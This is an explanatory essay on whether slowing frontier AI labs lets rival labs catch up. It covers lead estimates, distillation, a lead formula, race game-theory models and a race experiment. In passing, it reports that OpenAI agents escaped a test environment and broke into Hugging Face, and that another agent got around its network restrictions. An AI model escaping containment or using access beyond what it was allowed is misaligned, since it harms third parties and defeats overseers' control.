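# Does slowing frontier AI labs just let followers catch up and multiply competitors?

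## The objection and the three claims inside it

A frontier lab is a developer whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Followers are the labs and countries behind them that are trying to reach the same capabilities. A leader's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capabilities. If a lab with a nine-month lead stops for three months and its followers keep up their old pace, it has a six-month lead when it resumes.

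Some people want AI slowed because they think the models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives this reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries about losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and he wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for work on those risks to keep up.

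A common objection to slowing frontier labs is that it would backfire. A law or a promise to go slower tends to bind the leading labs while the labs behind them keep going. The leads shrink, more developers reach the frontier, and each has more reason to hurry. A careful leader would then have less room to be careful.

### Stein-Perlman's version

Zach Stein-Perlman set out this worry in April 2023 in *Slowing AI*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong. The research group AI Impacts supported the project and had published Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* the year before.

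Stein-Perlman favors slower AI. The sequence starts from the view that, "all else equal", a later arrival of powerful AI would reduce the risk of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the total risk of an existential catastrophe. In practice, a slowdown also changes who is ahead, how the labs regard each other and how fast they can speed up afterwards. Stein-Perlman therefore insists that slowing AI "is not monolithic" and that some ways of doing it would be great and others bad. Two of the warnings that follow make up the objection.

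One claim concerns which labs a measure slows. A safety-conscious lab can still cause a catastrophe, but it is more likely than others to slow down when its models become dangerous, to deploy them cautiously and to accept the alignment tax, meaning the extra time, money or lost performance involved in making a model safe. Slowing some developers more than others, known as differential slowing, is therefore harmful when it mainly slows the more careful ones. Stein-Perlman thought it would probably also be bad to slow Western developers relative to Chinese ones. Regulation inside the United States does that, while American export controls slow Chinese developers relative to Western ones.

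The other warning is about multipolarity, which Stein-Perlman uses to mean how many labs are near the frontier and how small the leads between them are. (Writers on AI also use "multipolar" for a future with many powerful AI systems, which is a different subject.) A measure that slows only the leading labs raises multipolarity even if those labs are no more careful than the rest.

The best-known reason this would be bad is racing, because a lab with a competitor close behind may go faster or spend less on safety. Stein-Perlman cautions that racing is "not well understood", which matters because public debate relies on this reason more than on any other. The remaining reasons do not depend on racing. Agreement is harder to reach among many labs than among few. Each additional lab that could build a catastrophic system adds another set of decisions that must all go right, though Stein-Perlman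 gives this framing less weight than others in the sequence. A short lead also leaves less time for the extra work needed to make a system safe (the "alignment tax"). A lab that is a year ahead can slow down alone and spend some of those months on safety without falling behind, which a lab six weeks ahead can hardly do. Finally, the number of leading labs and the relations between them affect how safely any of them will deploy a powerful system.

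### The exchange of August 2023

Four months later Stein-Perlman put the point more bluntly in a discussion of an AI pause on the EA Forum, the message board of the effective altruism movement. Stein-Perlman agreed that most people there would press a magic button that slowed dangerous AI work, but argued that no such button exists and that a moderately successful campaign might win something worse than nothing. A slowdown would be "likely net-negative" if it was not global, ended too early, was easy to evade, or mainly slowed cautious labs or even just the leading ones. The harm would come from greater multipolarity, a relative boost for less cautious developers, and compute overhang, the unused room to scale up training quickly that can make progress jump once a restriction ends.

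Read literally, this list counts against any law that a single country could pass, since no such law is global. Stein-Perlman did not estimate how large each harm would be, and "likely" is a judgment that readers can reasonably adjust for the measure they are considering.

The person asking the questions was less worried, replying that the leading labs were so far ahead that losing some of their lead would not matter, particularly if powerful AI was only about ten years off. Stein-Perlman gave even odds of human-level AI within nine years but still disagreed, arguing that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over Meta, Inflection and others, and that this would remain true. The two roughly agreed on when powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about the size of the lead, which is a factual question.

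They also differed over what a partial success might lead to. The questioner suspected that Stein-Perlman was demanding an immediately perfect strategy, when a modest win might show that a strategy worked and could be scaled up. Stein-Perlman replied that some modest wins would be exciting if they helped bring about worldwide monitoring of computing power, tests of large training runs for dangerous capabilities, and perhaps a cap on the computing power used in training. But most short-term wins that looked like a pause seemed to Stein-Perlman unlikely to lead to those measures. Their views were closer than they sounded, because both would judge a weak measure partly by the stronger one it made possible.

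### What has to be true

The objection joins three claims, each of which can be right or wrong without the others:

1. Slowing the leaders narrows the gap between them and the followers.
2. A narrower gap, with more labs near the frontier, makes AI development more dangerous.
3. The followers cannot be slowed too.

The objection holds only if all three claims are true. If followers progress mostly by copying the leaders, slowing the leaders may slow the followers too, and the gap may hardly shrink. If labs behave much the same with a rival three months behind as with one nine months behind, narrowing the gap does little harm. And if a law, treaty or chip control can also hold back the followers, the sensible response to the objection is to slow them too.

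The third claim can be true of one follower and false of another, so anyone who says "the followers won't stop" should say which followers they mean. An American law can bind every lab in the United States at once, but it has less power over a lab in Beijing. Stein-Perlman also thought two Western labs would find it easier to coordinate than a Western lab and a Chinese one.

Even if all three claims are true, they show only that a slowdown has a downside. For the objection to succeed, the harm from the smaller lead must also outweigh the value of the added time. Losing three months of lead to gain three months of safety work could be a good trade or a terrible one, depending partly on when it happens. Stein-Perlman holds that time is worth more when models are more capable, because researchers can then study systems close to the dangerous ones and the people in charge can see the risks more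 clearly. Slowing down now can also leave less time later, when it would be more valuable, because a lab persuaded to spend less on computing now may increase its spending faster afterwards.

### The objection in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the objection briefly at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reported the remark in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, also includes the warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

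Bessent asserts the third claim outright, but he fears China taking the lead, while Stein-Perlman fears a crowded frontier, whoever leads it. If the American lead is longer than a few months, a slowdown of that length could crowd the frontier without coming close to putting China in front. The government's version of the objection therefore needs a stronger form of the first claim, in which the gap closes and then reverses.

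The administration has also treated some agreement with China as possible. Eight days after the Breitbart event, Axios reported Bessent saying that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By November, Bessent described a dialogue on "superintelligence" in which the two governments would compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). It neither confirms nor refutes Bessent's premise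 about China.

Commentators have made the same case against particular proposals. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) criticizes the essay in which Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside the labs and checkpoints before new models ship. Leavy argues that a country can win at AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and modify, that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan assumes an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already downloaded. Leavy adds that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Downloads are evidence of adoption, but they don't measure how many months the best Chinese models are behind the best American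 ones, which the objection depends on.

The third group to take up the argument wants the option of a slowdown. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". It opened with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A day later it had 1,224, and by August 4 it had passed 1,300, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) in support. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the petition, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

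The full wording appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They write that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have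 one later.

These employees accept the objection for a lab acting alone and conclude that everyone must slow together. Axios described this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both held back. The standard way out is a coordinated slowdown, which binds several competitors at once by agreement or by law. It has to include the labs that would otherwise catch up, and Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent from the list of signatories.

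China is the harder case, and the economist Christian Catalini raised it at once, asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the American labs are in a prisoner's dilemma mainly with each other and less so with China. Hammond would settle the domestic problem first, through an industry agreement with exemptions from antitrust law, before turning to China. Amodei wants a slower pace, but in a second essay in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of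 slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, and try hard for a deal. It should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

Some critics reject the premise that a lab cannot stop alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI had just unilaterally paused some of its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, a partial pause after an accident is much easier than a sustained slowdown.

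The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further and denied that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving argues that when one lab stops, stopping becomes easier for the others, so a leader's pause may help to slow the followers. Irving grants that stopping alone makes sense only if the situation is dangerous enough, and in August 2026 thought that it was. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure of this position than two weeks earlier.

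## How to estimate how much of a lead a slowdown gives away

A three-month slowdown can shrink the leader's lead by three months or by almost nothing. Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) lists the factors that determine how much. The post is about American regulation and China, but most of the factors apply to any leader and follower.

The size of the lost lead depends largely on how much the rule slows the leader. Reporting incidents barely delays training, whereas strict limits on large training runs could delay it a lot. A rule that demands only what the leading labs already do doesn't slow them, but for the same reason it adds little safety. The loss also depends on how far behind the follower is and how much computing power it can get by buying chips, renting them through the cloud or smuggling them. Some of the follower's progress may also come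 from the leader's published research or leaked ideas.

Stein-Perlman guessed in 2023 that the US government should avoid slowing its leading labs much. Evidence that foreign labs were further behind than they seemed would have changed that view, so the size of the gap is a good place to start.

### How far behind the followers are

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These are an insider's rough bounds, and several organizations have tried to measure the gap directly.

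The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The center ran the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has a capability level θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model has even odds on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Fitting this formula to the results of many models puts them all on one scale. On that scale, DeepSeek's closest American match was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

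On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with American models only two months old, a much smaller gap than CAISI found. DeepSeek's technical paper estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained on.

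The research institute Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into a single index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap can change a lot within a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, about what Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March, which made the gap four months. Chinese models from three companies still scored about 145 between September and December, while Google reached 154 in November, so the gap had roughly doubled by December.

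The same data show that the American labs are close to each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, three and a half months after GPT-5 was released, and xAI's Grok 4 took about three months to match OpenAI's o3. These figures are approximate, because a single model's score is often uncertain by three points either way. By Epoch AI's count, the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress, and three points equal more than two months.

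More recent measurements mostly show a smaller gap. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This gap is between open and closed models, but many of the strongest open ones are Chinese. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

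Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat every American model in one test of front-end coding. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger scaling01 disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on an index weighted toward everyday coding and agent tasks, but it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index, and on hard mathematics it trailed an American model that was already seven months old. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of an American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the everyday-tasks index, so the 93 days don't measure how far it is behind the frontier.

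Some published estimates give the gap in test scores rather than months. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. A small difference in scores can mean a long delay, especially on tests where every good model is already close to full marks.

Most estimates in months look backward, counting how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A slowdown uses up the forward lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated both, and projected from the past progress of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai that they would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. The plausible range is about six and a half to twelve and a half months. Forward estimates are less certain because they assume that the follower keeps its present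 pace, but they suggest that a backward estimate can understate the lead when the leader is improving faster. Counting from release dates also misses some of the lead, since Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement.

A rough calculation can assume that the American lead over China is four to nine months and that the gap between the best American labs is three months or less.

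### How followers learn from leaders

A follower can learn some of what the leader found without having to rediscover it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways this knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, and DeepSeek built some of its own models on top of them. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Thieves have broken into at least one major AI company and stolen proprietary information, and other thefts may have gone unnoticed.

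Knowing that a method works is sometimes enough for a follower to catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept the details secret. But the release itself showed that letting a model work through a problem at length before answering was worth a large investment, and better security could not have hidden that. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

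Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has become the most contested way of copying. Arbel and Tokson recount that Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder thinks the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support the accusation, since it did far worse than its American rivals at exploiting software flaws. Perhaps Kimi K3 had copied the skills that appear freely in the outputs of Anthropic's models and lacked the ones kept out of them. This is weak evidence, though, because CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

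We know from the campaigns that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much it helps. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the everyday-tasks index have risen faster than American ones since autumn 2025, despite the American labs' advantage in chips and data. Distillation would explain this, but it could also be that catching up is easier than going first, that labs train for well-known tests, or that the two Chinese labs compared happen to have improved unusually fast.

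The more a follower relies on this copying, the more a slowdown at the leading labs slows it too. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that racing ahead often helps competitors advance. But a follower several months behind still has a backlog of existing models and papers to learn from, so a short pause by the leaders may not affect it for some time.

### A worked example

A simple formula puts these factors together. Let L be the lead in months before the slowdown. Let d be the effective delay, which is how much later the leader reaches each new capability because of the slowdown. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's new work. During the delay, a follower that needed nothing from the leader would gain d months. One that depends on the leader for a share s gains only d(1 − s), so:

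new lead = L − d(1 − s)

The following numbers are only an illustration. Take a lead of 6 months, an effective delay of 1.5 months and a share of 0.4. The follower gains 0.9 months, and the lead falls to 5.1. With the same six-month lead, other values of d and s give these results:

| Effective delay (months) | New lead if s = 0 | New lead if s = 0.4 | New lead if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
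| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The value of s hardly matters for a two-week delay, but for a six-month delay it determines whether the leader keeps most of its lead or loses all of it. The lead L vanishes when the delay d reaches L/(1 − s). For a six-month lead, that is six months if the follower is fully independent (s = 0) and ten months if s is 0.4.

The result also depends heavily on which follower is considered. A loss of 0.9 months is 15% of a six-month lead over a Chinese lab but 45% of a two-month lead over another American one. A slowdown can therefore change the ranking of American labs while hardly affecting their lead over Chinese ones.

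The formula leaves out the backlog of the leader's work that the follower has yet to copy, which affects when the loss occurs. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does exactly six months later, so that s is 1. If the leader stops for six weeks, the follower keeps copying older work and is four and a half months behind when the leader resumes. Several months later, it reaches the six weeks in which the leader produced nothing, has to wait, and falls six months behind again. The formula gives this final result, but on the day the leader resumes, the loss is closer to the whole delay, however much the follower copies. A high s should therefore give little reassurance to someone who expects the decisive moment to come within a few months.

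The least reliable number in the calculation is s, which depends partly on what the leader stops doing. Followers can still distill the leader's best model if the lab stops training but keeps selling access to it. If the lab keeps training but delays the release, it gives followers less to copy without slowing its own research, and its lead may even grow.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

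If the six weeks delayed everything Anthropic does, d would be about 1.4 months and, with s at 0.4, the company would lose about 25 days of lead. But Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project modeled the decision and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the model slightly understates the delay. If d is two and a half days, the loss is a day and a half.

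The estimates are so far apart because the delay stops only the big run while the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas in smaller experiments and improving existing models, and the big run can use what they learn when it starts in January. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help with AI research would interfere with that work more directly. In the same modeling, a 14-day waiting period that stays in place as AI takes over more of the research delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

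So an estimate has to separate three quantities. The calendar delay is how late a particular activity starts, here six weeks. The capability delay is how much later the lab reaches a given level of capability. The lost lead is how much closer the followers get, which also depends on what they do and how much they copy. News reports usually give the calendar delay, and using it as d in the formula will often overstate the lost lead.

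Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, because they are measuring different things. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, a rival may have the best product on the market for those six weeks, even if Anthropic's research has barely slowed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Losing customers costs the company revenue, but it affects the danger from AI only indirectly, for example by leaving a careful lab with less money for chips.

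Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the calendar delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use the computing power for their later training, as it might have done anyway. If so, even six weeks would be an overestimate.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 offer a rough check on such estimates. The first began in late July, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. In this later stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and many other experiments were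 waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden will last, because the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in testing got around its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). On October 23 the company said that training had resumed, so the pause lasted about four weeks (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

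There is no clear sign that a rival gained from either pause. On August 7 OpenAI had also slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But it began rolling Astra out in early September, Fortune (2026) reported, only weeks after the first pause. Moonshot's newest model was still well behind the best closed models in December. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, placed Anthropic at the forefront by late November, but its models had already been among the strongest in July. Anthropic, the rival best placed to take advantage, later delayed its own training.

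This is only mild evidence against the objection. The pauses were short and partial, and a loss of a week or two would be too small to detect with measurements that are uncertain by a month or more. Lotz notes that both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage. A leading lab can stop part of its training for a few weeks without an obvious change in who is ahead, but these pauses cannot show what would happen after six months.

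### When a temporary cap ends

A longer slowdown would probably be a limit on training, and the leader may recover some of the lead it lost when the limit ends. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a rule that holds growth in training compute to 2x a year when it would otherwise have been 10x. After two years, the largest training runs would use 4 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 100 times. If the rule then ended, this compute overhang would leave labs room for a 25-fold jump.

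Whether companies could start much larger training runs as soon as a cap ended depends on what they did while it was in force. If the rule limited only training runs, they might have kept buying chips to serve their customers, and could switch many of them to training within weeks. If the rule also discouraged them from ordering chips and building data centers, they would first have to add that capacity, which takes years. They would also need the money for the larger runs and the engineering skill to manage a big increase in scale without having worked up to it gradually. Better training methods discovered during the cap would make the jump in capability even larger.

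A full rebound would return the leader to roughly its earlier path. In the formula, d would shrink toward zero for any capability reached after the cap ends. The leader would regain much of its lead, but the world would lose most of the delay, and the most dangerous capabilities might arrive in quick succession.

The design of the cap also affects who is close behind when it ends. Suppose the cap sets one ceiling on training compute for everyone, rising 2x a year. The leader is already at the ceiling, and a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower can keep growing 10x a year until it reaches the ceiling, which takes about 17 months. If the cap ends after that, the two labs start level in training compute, and whichever has more chips ready can pull ahead.

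## How to judge whether smaller leads and more competitors raise the danger

If a slowdown shortens the leading lab's lead by two months, or lets a fourth company reach the frontier, whether a catastrophe becomes more likely depends on how the labs respond. Nobody has seen such a race finish, and the evidence consists of mathematical models, a laboratory experiment and a few years of company behavior.

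### A model in which safety depends on the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

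A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead over the second team. For example, if the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake it. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.3. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that it values at half as much as its own, which is also worth 0.3, so it has no reason to reduce its safety. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking it. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose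 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The risk of disaster in this example is 40%. Halving the lead to 0.15 halves the leader's safety to 0.3 and raises the risk to 70%, as the objection predicts. But if the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader is completely safe and can lose some of its lead without becoming less safe. Reducing enmity works as well as lengthening the lead. With a lead of 0.15 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety returns to 0.6.

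Adding teams raises the risk in this version because it shrinks the best team's average lead over the second-best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the risk from 67% to 83%. Adding teams also raises the risk when no team knows its own capability or any other team's.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 2, going from two teams to five still raises the risk from 19% to 44%. If capabilities range up to 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

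Frontier labs can test each other's released models, so their situation is probably closer to the version of Armstrong's model in which teams can see each other's capabilities. Even in that version, visibility can sometimes lower the risk. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points to work in which competitors give up when they learn that they are far behind. The more serious limitation is that Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does next. The leader also automatically uses its whole lead for safety, which real companies may not do.

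### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever causes it. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed and less on safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects that reaching the goal would do it more harm than good, because its rivals would expose it to the danger anyway.

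Their model also gives a reason to doubt the objection. A firm that can credibly commit to more safety and less speed should cause its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify why labs race. In Gan's model, three equal labs each choose how much computing power to devote to capability research while AI is taking over AI research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff.

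| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, the labs race because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the prize for speed first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement from a common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65%. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%,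 the prize's share is 69% in the first order and 20% in the second, with an average of 44%. The prize is a large part of the explanation, but its exact share depends on the assumptions.

In these results, adding a third lab does much more harm than adding a fourth, and adding a fifth does none, partly because labs can't put more than 95% of their computing power into research. A measure that lets one more company into an already crowded frontier might therefore add little danger. But the table is based on the assumption that the total hazard at a given research share is the same regardless of the number of labs. When Gan instead gives every additional lab its own hazard, total risk rises with each one.

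These numbers are meant to illustrate how the race works, not to forecast it. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would put half their computing power into research. Safety spending is fixed at 5%, so the labs can race by going faster but not by neglecting safety. The labs also start level, so the model tests the effect of the number of competitors but not the size of a lead.

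Two of Gan's other results count against the idea that a small lead is dangerous in itself. First, if every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals. Second, when one of the three labs gives up its position by almost stopping its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, though this is only 27% of the reduction a common rule achieves. Rivals might speed up instead if the prize were smaller.

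*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which closing the gap between firms can even be part of the safe outcome. Two profit-maximizing firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, pacing is stable and both firms racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

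A leader that paces itself may stop and let the follower catch up, after which the two advance together as fast as safety allows. This benefits the leader only if the follower then cooperates. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down for a rival that never cooperates earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite: knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In their model each team chooses once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. Repeated moves seem more realistic, since labs train and release several models a year, though pacing is easier to maintain between two firms than among five.

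Tan (2026) presents a gloomier model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A competitor expects its rival to press on and leave almost nothing for whoever comes second. Because a catastrophe would hurt the competitor equally whether it won or lost, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, and even an enormous shared danger does not stop the race. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, Tan's competitors cannot reduce the danger by pausing. The choice between the two models depends on whether the follower really would go ahead even if the leader paused. Competition can also slow deployment, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026, *AI Safety and Competition*).

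### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played an AI race game in pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

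In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), two players who both chose Safe earned 1 each per round, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, or the players split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

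The results did not support the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it.

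The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind matters, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

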